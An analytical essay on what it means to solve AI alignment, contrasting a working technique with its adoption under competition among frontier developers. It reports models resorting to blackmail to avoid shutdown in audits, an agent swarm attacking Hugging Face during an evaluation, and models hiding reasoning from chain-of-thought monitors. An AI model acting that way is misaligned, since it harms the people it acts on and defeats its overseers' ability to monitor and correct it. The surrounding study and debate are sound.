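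Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* lists open problems suggested by the company's alignment researchers, including how to measure a model's alignment, monitor its behaviour and oversee systems that are smarter than people. None of the headings concerns getting other developers to use the results. One suggestion involves governance, but it concerns rules for groups of interacting AI agents. Anthropic wrote the list for technical researchers and doesn't claim that it is complete, so the omission is weak evidence about how much the company cares about adoption.

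In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published on OpenAI's website in September 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes alignment as getting AI to "try to do the right thing" by human standards. He distinguishes goal alignment (whether an AI tries to achieve the goal it has been given) from value alignment (whether it keeps to general principles in unfamiliar situations). He says future systems should hold human values whether or not they think people are supervising them. A company could achieve both kinds of alignment whatever its rivals did.

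### Solvable, unsolved or improving?

Three researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have assessed progress on alignment in more detail. They wrote in their own names, not on behalf of their companies.

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, argued in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that the problem increasingly looks solvable. His main evidence is from automated audits, in which one AI system puts the model being tested in a difficult situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to make it misbehave. A second AI system judges the result. Anthropic's models improved greatly on this measure over six months of 2025. Fairly simple changes to training almost eliminated one kind of misbehaviour, which had included blackmail to avoid being shut down.

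Leike calls these audits the best measure available but "very imperfect". Later events suggest that good audit results don't guarantee good behaviour everywhere. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that similar but less severe incidents had happened at his company.

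Leike thinks the unsolved part is aligning systems so capable that people can no longer understand what they do. He thinks humans can avoid solving this directly by building an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. That AI can then work on aligning superintelligence. One reader objected that human science corrects its errors because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model might all make the same subtle mistake.

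Leike leaves competition almost entirely out of his test, although he has written elsewhere about the alignment tax. He worries that AI may improve too fast for researchers to keep up, but his final criterion, that "our models are actually aligned", refers to Anthropic's own systems. He also notes that it would be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude that was just as capable. Meeting his criterion would therefore leave the world exposed to anyone who wanted to build one.

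Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's stress-testing team, is more worried. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document he wrote for colleagues, he argues that most current models are pretty well aligned, but that developers have not yet encountered the main reasons to expect alignment to be hard. He is most concerned about training on long tasks such as running a business, which could reward a system for gathering resources and power. In early 2024 he put the chance that this would be a catastrophic problem at 20–25%. He wants a training process that developers can trust to work the first time, even when they can't fully check the result.

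Hubinger discusses rival developers mainly as a source of time pressure. An automated researcher might need a long time to solve the hard problems, and developers might not have that time "if we're locked in a race". He also wants experiments that show the hard problems are real, partly to persuade the rest of the world to invest in solving them. Technical research could therefore supply an alignment technique and also make other developers more willing to adopt one.

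Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, thinks alignment is improving too slowly. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) shows models becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. He disagrees with people who think current alignment is good enough to let AI systems finish the research. He expects the work to need many rounds of experiments, while companies keep using AI for increasingly important tasks.

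Barak puts society's readiness on a separate graph, which he considers the worst news of his four graphs. Governments are not preparing for dangerous capabilities or cooperating enough on safety. He thinks this lack of readiness may be the best argument for a pause, but he doesn't consider a pause feasible and isn't confident that governments would use the time well. He judges alignment against the stakes, so a technique that was good enough one year could be inadequate the next if the stakes rise. Competition affects his test indirectly, by making the stakes rise faster.

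### The case for keeping research and adoption apart

The method standard suits the way these companies divide the work. Leike's team can change how Anthropic trains Claude, but not how a rival trains its models. Somebody who could negotiate with the rival might know nothing about training. If the research team couldn't count anything as a success until the negotiations were done, it would have no useful target.

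Researchers can also test whether they are making progress. Anthropic could compare models released six months apart and see whether the later ones behaved better in its audits, but it can't run a similar test of whether every frontier developer would pay an extra 30% for a technique. The outcome standard can use a forecast of the competition instead, as the previous section suggested, but the forecast would be much less reliable than the audit.

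The distinction also helps people decide what to do next. If nobody has a working technique, a law requiring developers to use one would be pointless, so the obvious priority is more research. If a technique exists and companies refuse to use it, a law may help much more than another research project. The computer scientist Stuart Russell holds a view that is hard to express without this distinction. Transformer reports that he thinks safe, aligned AI is possible, but that the world won't get it without regulation. Companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer to bring the risk down to the level people accept from nuclear reactors.

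### The case against

A company could announce a solution that competition prevented it from using. Suppose Anthropic discovered the costly method with its closest rivals only weeks behind. Under the method standard, it could truthfully say it had solved alignment. But it might not use the method on its strongest systems, because the extra 30% could make it lose its lead, and its rivals would have the same reason to refuse. Legislators who heard the announcement might think the danger had passed, just when a law requiring the method would do the most good.

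A more careful company could announce that its method works for anyone willing to pay 30% more, and that it doesn't expect everyone to pay. This would be accurate by either standard but less impressive, so a company with something to sell has a reason to leave out the qualifications.

Another objection is that companies help create the competition they treat as a separate problem. Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He adds that this doesn't mean he thinks greatly accelerating the research is the right collective choice. If every frontier developer reasoned this way, they would create a race that none of them recommended, and each could describe it as a failure of governance.

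In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political scientist Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow. This is a good reason for someone outside the company to judge whether its technique is enough to protect the public, though it doesn't show that the company's proposals are wrong or that its researchers use a bad definition.

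### A pause that depends on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires more safeguards as the company's models become more capable. Under this policy, Anthropic originally pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, regardless of what its rivals did. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

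The change follows from the argument that a company that pauses alone mostly helps those that keep going. But it also makes Anthropic's precautions depend partly on how close its rivals are, which is irrelevant under the method standard. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months is not a significant lead, Anthropic's policy will rarely require a pause.

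In September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned swarm might do. He feared that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

His plan has three steps, and most of it needs somebody other than Anthropic to act. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check its training and safety practices. Anthropic committed to this alone. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

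Amodei wants the slowdown mainly to give researchers more time. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to work on alignment. A supporter of the method standard could accept all of this and still think that a finished technique would need no further coordination.

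Pachocki's essay is harder to reconcile with the method standard. He believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". By this test, techniques that are good enough for a company scaling slowly could be inadequate for one scaling fast. Competition affects how fast companies scale, so it also affects whether their techniques are good enough.

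Pachocki is particularly concerned about monitoring. OpenAI mainly monitors models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. The company avoids rewarding or punishing this reasoning in training, so that models have no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. But the method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, they are getting better at manipulating their written reasoning, and they can do more without writing it out. Pachocki expects the level of confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress.

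He writes that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but that "broader interventions are required". He wants binding safety requirements for continued development, which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He also sees a strong argument against slowing too much, because people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against dangerous systems.

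### Why Amodei wants a law

Amodei (2026) goes further in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, which proposes legislation for frontier developers. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he argues that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that didn't comply could endanger the public. He wants safety rules to be compulsory, as they are for aircraft and medicines. This argument would still hold if researchers had already found a working alignment technique.

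The law would let regulators block the training or release of models that passed certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety. Amodei doesn't propose specific thresholds. He also wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a much more capable model to help build its successors, with an exception for safety work.

In January, Amodei had similarly treated governance as separate from technical work, but also as necessary. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that addressing the risks would take both voluntary action by companies and government action that applies to everyone.

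Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes AI can be built safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. If Amodei said yes, lack of coordination would be his main objection to a pause. If he said no, as Mowshowitz expects, he would be relying much more on his belief that careful companies can make AI safe. Mowshowitz says he doesn't see an explanation for that belief.

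### How much will one company do alone?

Amodei has a theory, the "Race to the Top", of how safety techniques spread without a law. A company publishes a technique or adopts a responsible practice, and others copy it to attract staff and customers. He asks people who join Anthropic because of some practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

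The theory seems to have worked for embedded evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Six researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, have had near-employee access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Mowshowitz welcomes this but thinks neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, because companies have trade secrets to protect. Such evaluators could help with the inspected method, at least between American companies, if they saw enough of the training to confirm that a developer had used it.

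Practices that slow a company down are harder to spread. In November Anthropic announced that it had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. In Li Gan's model of an 18-month takeoff, the slower method would cause a delay of about the same length. So one company has accepted such a delay without an agreement, at least once. A rival that doesn't copy the delay gains six weeks, which is much more than it would gain by refusing to admit evaluators.

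Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) relays Reuters' observation that this is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law. The difference is only a rough guide to how much more delay he would accept if his rivals had to accept it too, because he describes the company's steps as experiments and the two rules don't necessarily cover the same models.

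### Sharing a technique and agreeing on a pace

American companies may have more legal freedom to share an alignment technique than to agree on a slowdown. Amodei wrote in September that coordinating on the pace of AI development would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements.

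Officials have generally doubted that companies need an antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, argued that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety collaboration. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the government's guidance on sharing information about cyber threats doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. If that is right, companies could probably share the instructions for any of the three hypothetical methods, but agreeing to the two-year freeze that the slow method requires would be legally riskier.

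Kitson's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (2026) reports that by mid-September OpenAI had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks. The White House accord of 29 September commits its signatories to regular meetings on safety standards. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* suggests that this clause might serve as the antitrust waiver Amodei wanted and could be the most important part of the document.

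The accord doesn't set a common pace, however. It makes every company responsible for developing its own technology safely, and its four commitments concern internal controls, the teams that oversee them, outside assessments and reports to the board. In December the signatories agreed on milestones for carrying these out, none of which limits how fast a company may improve its models. The companies are due to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by the end of January 2027, and will aim to have board committees review their compliance by then, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

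The companies also disagree about what should slow down. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's September essay, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". But Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could choose not to release new capabilities. Withholding releases would do little to prevent a loss of control inside a company, where a system can escape before anyone releases it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were taking part in an internal evaluation. Meanwhile the companies kept releasing products, including new Anthropic models on 28 September and 7 October, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*.

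Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. In his view, each company can decide when its own systems are safe enough, whereas Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks one careless company could endanger everyone. Both companies could sign the accord because it doesn't require them to settle that disagreement.

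## Can a technical solution be separated from the society that must use it?

The method standard and the outcome standard both treat an alignment technique as separate from the society that has to use it. Several writers doubt that the two can be separated so easily. If they are right, both standards depend on a distinction that may not exist.

### Problems with no technical solution

*The Tragedy of the Commons*, by the biologist Garrett Hardin (1968), defines a technical solution as one that changes only the techniques of the natural sciences and demands little or no change in people's values or moral ideas. Hardin argued that some problems have no such solution, such as how to win at tick-tack-toe against an opponent who plays perfectly. A player could win by hitting the opponent over the head, but that would mean abandoning the game.

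Hardin took the idea from *National Security and the Nuclear Test Ban* (1964), an article on the nuclear arms race by Jerome Wiesner, who had been President Kennedy's science adviser, and Herbert York, a former chief scientist at the Pentagon. They observed that both superpowers kept gaining military power while losing security. A Soviet attack could have caused millions of American casualties in the early 1950s and about 100 million by 1964. Better defences offered little hope, because if the attacker had ten missiles for each important target, a defence that stopped 90% of them would still let through one per target. Wiesner and York concluded that the dilemma had "no technical solution".

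Hardin quoted this conclusion without judging whether it was right. He left out the optimistic passage that follows, in which Wiesner and York recommended a ban on all nuclear tests. They hoped the ban's inspections would build enough trust for disarmament. Such a ban needed better technology as well as an agreement, because inspectors had to detect underground explosions. The Federation of American Scientists reported in its *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1963) that congressional hearings had revealed a considerable advance in detection since 1961. So a problem with no purely technical solution may still need technical work.

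Under Hardin's definition, whether the costly method is a technical solution depends on how one words the problem. If the problem is how to build an aligned system, the method qualifies, because a willing developer needs only the instructions and an extra 30%. But preventing a loss of control would also require developers to put everyone's safety above their own position in the race, or governments to make them do so, and the method is therefore not a technical solution to that problem. The wording also matters in tick-tack-toe, where no technique guarantees a win but a player who knows the game can always avoid losing.

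An alignment technique with no efficiency loss might be a technical solution to both problems, since it requires almost nothing of anyone. Hardin doesn't say how much change counts as "little", so his boundary is a matter of degree, like Christiano's range from a 10% efficiency gap to a tenfold one.

For problems without a technical solution, Hardin recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes that make it cheaper for a factory to clean its waste than to dump it. Beryl Crowe (1969), in *The Tragedy of the Commons Revisited*, replied that many of the same problems have no current political solution either. Hardin had assumed that people could agree on how to weigh competing goods, that coercion would work, and that regulators would protect the public. Crowe doubted all three, and described how industries often capture the agencies that regulate them. So even if getting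 people to adopt the costly method is a political problem, politicians may not be able to solve it.

Hardin's main example was population growth, and he thought only limits on the freedom to have children could prevent ruin. Birth rates have since fallen in most countries, largely without coercion, as contraception spread and people came to want smaller families. Because technology and values changed together, it is hard to say whether the solution was technical.

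### Critch on research and its users

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who runs the company Encultured AI, makes a related argument about safety research. Critch (2024), in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. People can misuse any technical advance in AI safety or alignment.
2. Whether an advance does good or harm depends on who receives it and what they do with it.
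3. So no advance is safe or helpful in itself, and researchers who want to help humanity need a model of how people will use their work.

An AI that obeys its users will also obey a user who wants help building a dangerous AI. Companies use alignment research to release better products sooner, so Critch thinks this research almost always brings powerful AI closer. He doesn't think this is always bad, and he was glad that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly because it helped the public understand what was happening in AI.

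The outcome standard is harder to apply because an alignment technique can change the competition it has to withstand. Suppose a method slows development but is good enough for a developer two months ahead of its rivals. If the method also makes AI more useful to customers, investors may put more money into every developer, and the lead may shrink to one month. The method would then no longer be adequate, because its discovery intensified the competition. Anyone who uses the outcome standard therefore has to forecast what competition would be like once the technique exists.

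Under Critch's conclusion, an advance that would be harmful in some societies could still be very helpful in this one. Suppose misaligned AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and misuse has an independent 5% chance, for a total risk of 24%. If a technique halves the risk from misalignment but raises the risk from misuse to 8%, the total falls to 17%. If it raises the risk from misuse to 20%, the total rises to 28%. As Critch says, researchers need a social model to know which case they are in, but they may well conclude from it that they should go ahead.

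People will also disagree about how much an alignment technique can achieve. Critch estimates that the largest share of existential risk comes from problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators. This claim depends on distinguishing those problems from misalignment. An AI that obediently helps its user destroy the world is aligned with that user, so his argument separates "aligned" from "safe" and does not challenge the method standard.

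### Krueger on who pays for safety

Krueger argues that alignment alone is not enough because safety is a common good, which developers have too little incentive to pay for. Knowing how to align a system doesn't change who pays for safety or who benefits from it.

Krueger imagines a system that would earn its developer a billion dollars and has a one in a million chance of killing everybody. With about eight billion people alive, that is an expected 8,000 deaths, but the developer's own risk of dying is about the same as from a few hours' driving. Krueger says he wouldn't take the gamble, but that if such systems exist, everyone will probably die very quickly. Developers would have to launch nearly 700,000 of these systems before the chance of extinction reached 50%, but only seven if each had a 10% chance of killing everybody.

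This argument wouldn't apply to a technique that put developers at no disadvantage. Developers also gain something from alignment, since customers want AI that does as they ask. Krueger responds with what he calls the "ditch of danger". Developers have little reason to release a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful. They have a huge incentive to release a better aligned one that is useful enough to make a fortune, even though it still isn't trustworthy. Partial progress could therefore be more dangerous than none.

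Developers might adopt only the part of the costly method that helps them sell their product. Suppose the method adds 30% to a system's cost, of which 10% makes the system behave well with customers and 20% prevents it from seizing power. A company could spend only the first 10% and still sell an excellent product. Krueger dislikes the term "alignment tax" partly because it suggests that a developer simply pays and then has an aligned system. Some of the cost is for assurance, meaning good evidence that the system is safe, and customers may not notice when that evidence is missing.

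Like Critch, Krueger relies on the boundary between a technical solution and the society that uses it, even though he might seem to attack it. He treats alignment and incentives as separate problems when he says that alignment doesn't solve the problem of incentives.

### Is "solving alignment" a category mistake?

A more direct attack comes from Nate Sharpe (2025), in *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake*. A category mistake is the error of treating something as a kind of thing it isn't, as in asking how much Tuesday weighs. Sharpe's argument has this form:

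1. People can solve a problem only if it has a definite target that stays still.
2. Nobody agrees on whom AI should be aligned with, and both AI and people will keep changing.
3. So people can maintain alignment but never solve it, just as nobody publishes a paper that solves marriage or geopolitics.

Sharpe lists several groups that AI could be aligned with, including individual users, shareholders, democratic majorities and AI developers, and their wishes conflict. But almost all of them would want to avoid losing control of AI. A technique that prevented this would be valuable even if they still disagreed about everything else, so this part of his argument applies mainly to broader definitions of alignment.

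His point about change is stronger, but it doesn't show that "solved" is the wrong word. A city never finishes treating its water, yet engineers have solved the problem of making water safe to drink, because they know a reliable procedure and repeat it. One commenter on Sharpe's essay similarly argued that an automated system that managed and negotiated well would count as a solution to problems that need constant management. The commenter added that such an AI would also have to "win" against other systems, which many people would not want any AI to do.

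Sharpe is right that maintenance matters, particularly for a technique that depends on coordination. Developers would have to pay for the costly method again with every new generation of systems. Suppose each of six developers has a 99% chance of using it each time. Over ten generations, the chance that all six use it every time is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. An agreement that looks secure at first could therefore fail later, even if the method still works.

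### Is a blurred boundary still useful?

People can separate the design of an alignment technique from the politics of its adoption, even if some work, such as making the technique easier to inspect, belongs to both. The distinction is useful without an exact boundary, just as the distinction between day and night is.

A boundary also keeps a technical task manageable. *Risk of What*, a paper on the meaning of safety in AI, argues that safety engineers should consider psychological harms as well as physical ones. But it opposes adding systemic harms as such, because engineers would then have to guard against more undesirable outcomes than their methods for identifying and evaluating risks could handle. An alignment team would have the same difficulty if it had to predict elections and trade wars before it could assess a training method.

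Critics worry that drawing a boundary around the technical problem makes people forget the problems outside it. *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge*, by Stephen Casper, notes that research agendas in AI safety commonly revolve around the technical problem. A reader denied that technical researchers generally think solving it would be sufficient, and the reply was that large parts of the field act as if they did. But people can also use the boundary to draw attention to the problems outside it. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (Dickens, 2025) lists misuse, mass unemployment and other dangers that would remain after alignment was solved. The term "post-alignment problems" is clear, but it would be misleading for the slow method, because governments would have to arrange the two-year freeze before anyone had an aligned system.

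Separating a technical solution from society does harm when it leads engineers to ignore facts about users that affect the design. The Edinburgh Futures Institute gives the example of pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood. During the covid pandemic they routinely failed to detect dangerously low levels in darker-skinned patients, because their designers had not made sure they were accurate for everyone. The designers could have avoided this technical failure only by thinking about who would use the device. Alignment researchers who know that developers won't accept a 30% tax have a similar reason to look for a method with a lower one.

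### The comparison with covid

Technical success and political failure also seem easy to tell apart in the covid pandemic. In the discussion of *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI safety advocacy* (2023), a commenter wrote that humanity did brilliantly on the technical problem but still failed overall because of politics. The commenter wondered whether alignment could go the same way, if somebody solved it "on a whiteboard somewhere" but politics kept the solution from being used in time.

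The comparison with vaccines supports the method standard as a description of how people talk. Few people would say that scientists had failed to invent a covid vaccine because some governments distributed it badly. But an invention is not enough, because bad distribution would still leave people unprotected.

A vaccine protects the person who takes it, so each extra dose does some good even if other people refuse it. An alignment technique that needs global coordination, however, gives a careful developer little protection from a reckless rival. Governments could also learn from their mistakes between waves of covid, but losing control of AI might leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

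Coordinating on AI should in one respect be easier than running a vaccination campaign, which has to reach billions of people, because only a handful of companies build frontier AI. Katja Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, questions the common belief that coordination on AI is incredibly hard. She points out that four of the people apparently giving in to the pressures of the race also say that AI poses a huge, imminent risk to humanity.

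### Is the dispute only about a word?

We can test whether a disagreement is only about the word "solved" by describing the situation without it. Suppose Ana says that a method solves alignment and Ben says that it doesn't. They agree that it works, that it costs 30% extra, which developers would skip it, and how likely a catastrophe would then be. Without the word "solved", they would describe the situation in the same way, so to that extent their dispute is verbal.

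In most real disputes, people disagree about facts as well as about the word "solved", so they would still disagree if nobody used it. Another commenter in the covid discussion expected simple tricks to be enough to align AI, but saw no reason to expect one that would make governments competent to regulate it. MIRI researchers think alignment is much harder than that.

Even if Ana and Ben agreed on all the figures, they could disagree about the fair way to divide the remaining work and its cost. Suppose six developers are each building a $1 billion system. A law requiring the costly method would cost them $300 million each, or $1.8 billion in total. Or the public could spend $1.5 billion on research that cuts the tax to 5%, which every developer would pay voluntarily. That would cost each developer $50 million, so the total would still be $1.8 billion. Ana might say that the researchers have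 done their job and that companies should pay to make their own products safe. Ben might say that researchers should still find a method people will use, and that the public should pay because everyone benefits.

They might also disagree about whom to blame for a catastrophe. Ana would probably blame the companies that skipped the method, while Ben might also blame the researchers who stopped work while the method was still too expensive. Neither judgement follows from the word "solved" alone, since somebody could call alignment unsolved and still hold the companies entirely responsible.

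The definition of "solved" matters when a promise or a rule depends on it. Suppose governments agreed to halt AI development "until alignment is solved", and researchers then discovered the costly method. The halt would end at once under the method standard, and developers could then race without using the method. Under the outcome standard, the halt would continue until the method was cheap enough for developers to adopt or a law required them to use it. The governments could avoid this dispute by listing the conditions for ending the halt instead of using the word "solved".

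## How does the answer change estimates of the risk of catastrophe?

A forecast that alignment will be "solved" is ambiguous in the same way as a treaty that uses the word. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that researchers have a 60% chance of finding a method that works, and that if they find one, there is a 30% chance that enough developers will adopt it to prevent a loss of control. If asked how likely alignment is to be solved, Ana would say 60% because she uses the method standard, while Ben would say 18% (0.6 × 0.3) because he uses the outcome standard.

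Both of them expect the same things:

- an 18% chance that a method works and enough developers adopt it
- a 42% chance that a method works and too few developers adopt it
- a 40% chance that researchers find no working method.

They disagree only about whether the 42% counts as solved. If the journalist averages their answers and reports 39%, that figure won't match any estimate either of them holds.

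### Counting competition twice, or not at all

Someone who takes Ben's 18% as a purely technical estimate might multiply it by the 30% chance of adoption, to account for companies racing, and get 5.4%. Ben had already allowed for competition, so this counts it twice. Someone who reads Ana's 60% might make the opposite mistake and take it as the chance that the world will be protected, which leaves competition out.

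To see the effect on estimates of catastrophe, suppose that a loss of control has a 50% chance of happening if the world is unprotected and no chance if it is protected. (An unprotected world might survive because governments halt AI development, for instance, or because the systems turn out to be less dangerous than people feared.)

| How the reader treats competition | Chance that the world is protected | Chance of a loss of control |
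|---|---|---|
| Counts it once | 18% | 41% |
| Counts it twice | 5.4% | 47% |
| Leaves it out | 60% | 20% |

Leaving competition out is a larger error than counting it twice, both here and in general. If a is the chance that a method works and b is the chance that it is adopted widely enough given that it works, the chance of both is ab. Leaving competition out gives a, which is too high by a(1 − b). Counting it twice gives ab², which is too low by ab(1 − b). The second error is b times the first, so it is always smaller in percentage points.

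Double counting can still lead people to fund the wrong work. Suppose a campaign could raise the chance of adoption from 30% to 60%. If the chance of a working method is 60%, the campaign would add 18 percentage points to the chance of protection. The reader who thinks the technical chance is only 18% would expect it to add 5.4 points. The same reader would overestimate the value of research, expecting nearly 25 points from raising the technical chance to 100% when, with adoption still at 30%, it would add 12.

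### What kind of uncertainty does each number express?

Whether there is an alignment method that developers could use without large sacrifices depends partly on how advanced AI systems work. That part is already settled, even though nobody knows the answer. In Carlsmith's terms, it is part of the problem profile. Whether developers will adopt the method depends on choices that executives, voters and governments haven't made yet.

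The 60% depends on both whether an affordable method exists and whether researchers find it in time. It might combine an 80% chance that such a method exists with a 75% chance that researchers find it in time if it does. More funding could raise the 75%, but even perfect research couldn't raise the total above 80%. New evidence could justify revising the 80%, but no amount of effort would change whether the method exists.

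A forecast of adoption can also affect adoption. If legislators read that there is only a 30% chance of enough developers using a working method, they may pass a law requiring it, and the forecast will turn out too low. Executives might instead decide there is no point in going first, which would make the forecast more accurate. This is a reason to treat the 30% as a prediction of what people will do if nothing changes their minds, rather than a limit on adoption.

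People's choices matter in the remaining 40% of cases too. Carlsmith is disturbed by how many approaches to alignment seem to imply that "if the problem is hard, then our plan is to die". If no practical method exists, people can still refrain from building the most dangerous systems. So even if alignment were impossible, that wouldn't by itself make a catastrophe certain.

### Why the two probabilities are linked

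The chance of adoption depends on which method researchers find. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the best working method is cheap and a 40% chance that it is expensive. Developers have a 70% chance of adopting a cheap method widely enough and a 10% chance of adopting an expensive one. The chance that the world is protected is then

(0.2 × 0.7) + (0.4 × 0.1) = 0.18

These figures describe Ben's beliefs in more detail and give the same total, since 30% of 60% is 18%. But no actual method has a 30% chance of adoption. If researchers could make every working method cheap, the chance of protection would rise from 18% to 42% without any change in politics. Someone who treated the 30% as a fixed fact about politics would miss this.

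Research and adoption tend to succeed together because other causes can affect both. A slowdown would give researchers more time and show that governments were able to coordinate. A public that took the danger seriously might pay for research and support regulation.

Harder alignment can also make adoption more likely. If alignment is very hard, AI systems may cause more frightening incidents, which could persuade governments to act. If it looks easy, developers may stop worrying and skip the parts of a method that customers don't notice. A forecaster should therefore estimate how likely adoption is if a method works, rather than how likely governments are to cooperate in general.

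### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith made a more detailed estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), several years before his essays on solving alignment. He used six premises to argue for the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. The argument concerns what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware). These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or hacking. They also make plans and understand how gaining power would help them.

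Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The last column is an interpretation of the reasons he gives.

| Premise | Probability | Part played by competition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable to build. | 65% | None. He relies on forecasts of AI progress. |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | Small. The main reason is that they would be useful, though rivalry may push companies to automate more. |
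| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | Large. Rivalry makes people more willing to deploy a risky system. |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power against their developers' intentions and do more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | Large. Less responsible developers go ahead, and others follow so as not to fall behind. |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | Indirect. The world might still cooperate in time to stop it. |
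| 6. The result is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | None. |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%. The note gives only a new total, so it doesn't show whether he had become more worried about alignment, competition or the speed of AI progress. The original 5% includes a 65% chance that APS systems would arrive by 2070. A reader who now thinks they are certain to arrive by then can replace the 65% with 100%, which raises the product to about 8%.

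Premise 3 depends on competition as well as technical difficulty. It compares aligned systems with misaligned ones that people would still want to use, and what people want to use depends partly on what their rivals use. Carlsmith illustrates this with genetically engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than humans and would seize power given a good opportunity. They can design vaccines, plan election campaigns and make a billion dollars. Some people would use them despite the danger, and people who refused would lose elections and market share to those who used them.

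He doesn't assume that competition always overrides safety. Drug companies gain a lot by being first to market, but they don't seem to race to the bottom on safety, possibly because of regulation, legal liability and market forces. He expects similar pressures to discourage some developers from using systems they aren't sure about.

Carlsmith gives premise 3 a 40% chance of being true, but this doesn't imply a 60% chance that alignment will be solved, on either standard. The premise could be true even if researchers had found the slow method, because building aligned systems with it would still be much harder than building attractive misaligned ones. The premise could also become false without any technical progress, if new liability laws made risky systems unattractive.

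The inspected method exposes a gap in the argument. It makes aligned systems almost as easy to build as misaligned ones, so premise 3 is false. But developers who don't trust each other might still not use it, and one of them might lose control. Carlsmith allows for such gaps in general terms. He describes the product of his premises' probabilities as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false, and says he would probably add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit them.

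Anyone who doubles Carlsmith's estimate to allow for an AI race is probably counting the race twice. Someone who thinks he underestimated the effect of a race should change premises 3 and 4 instead. For example, raising premise 3 from 40% to 60% and premise 4 from 65% to 80% would increase the overall estimate from about 5% to about 9%.

### Greenblatt's five plans

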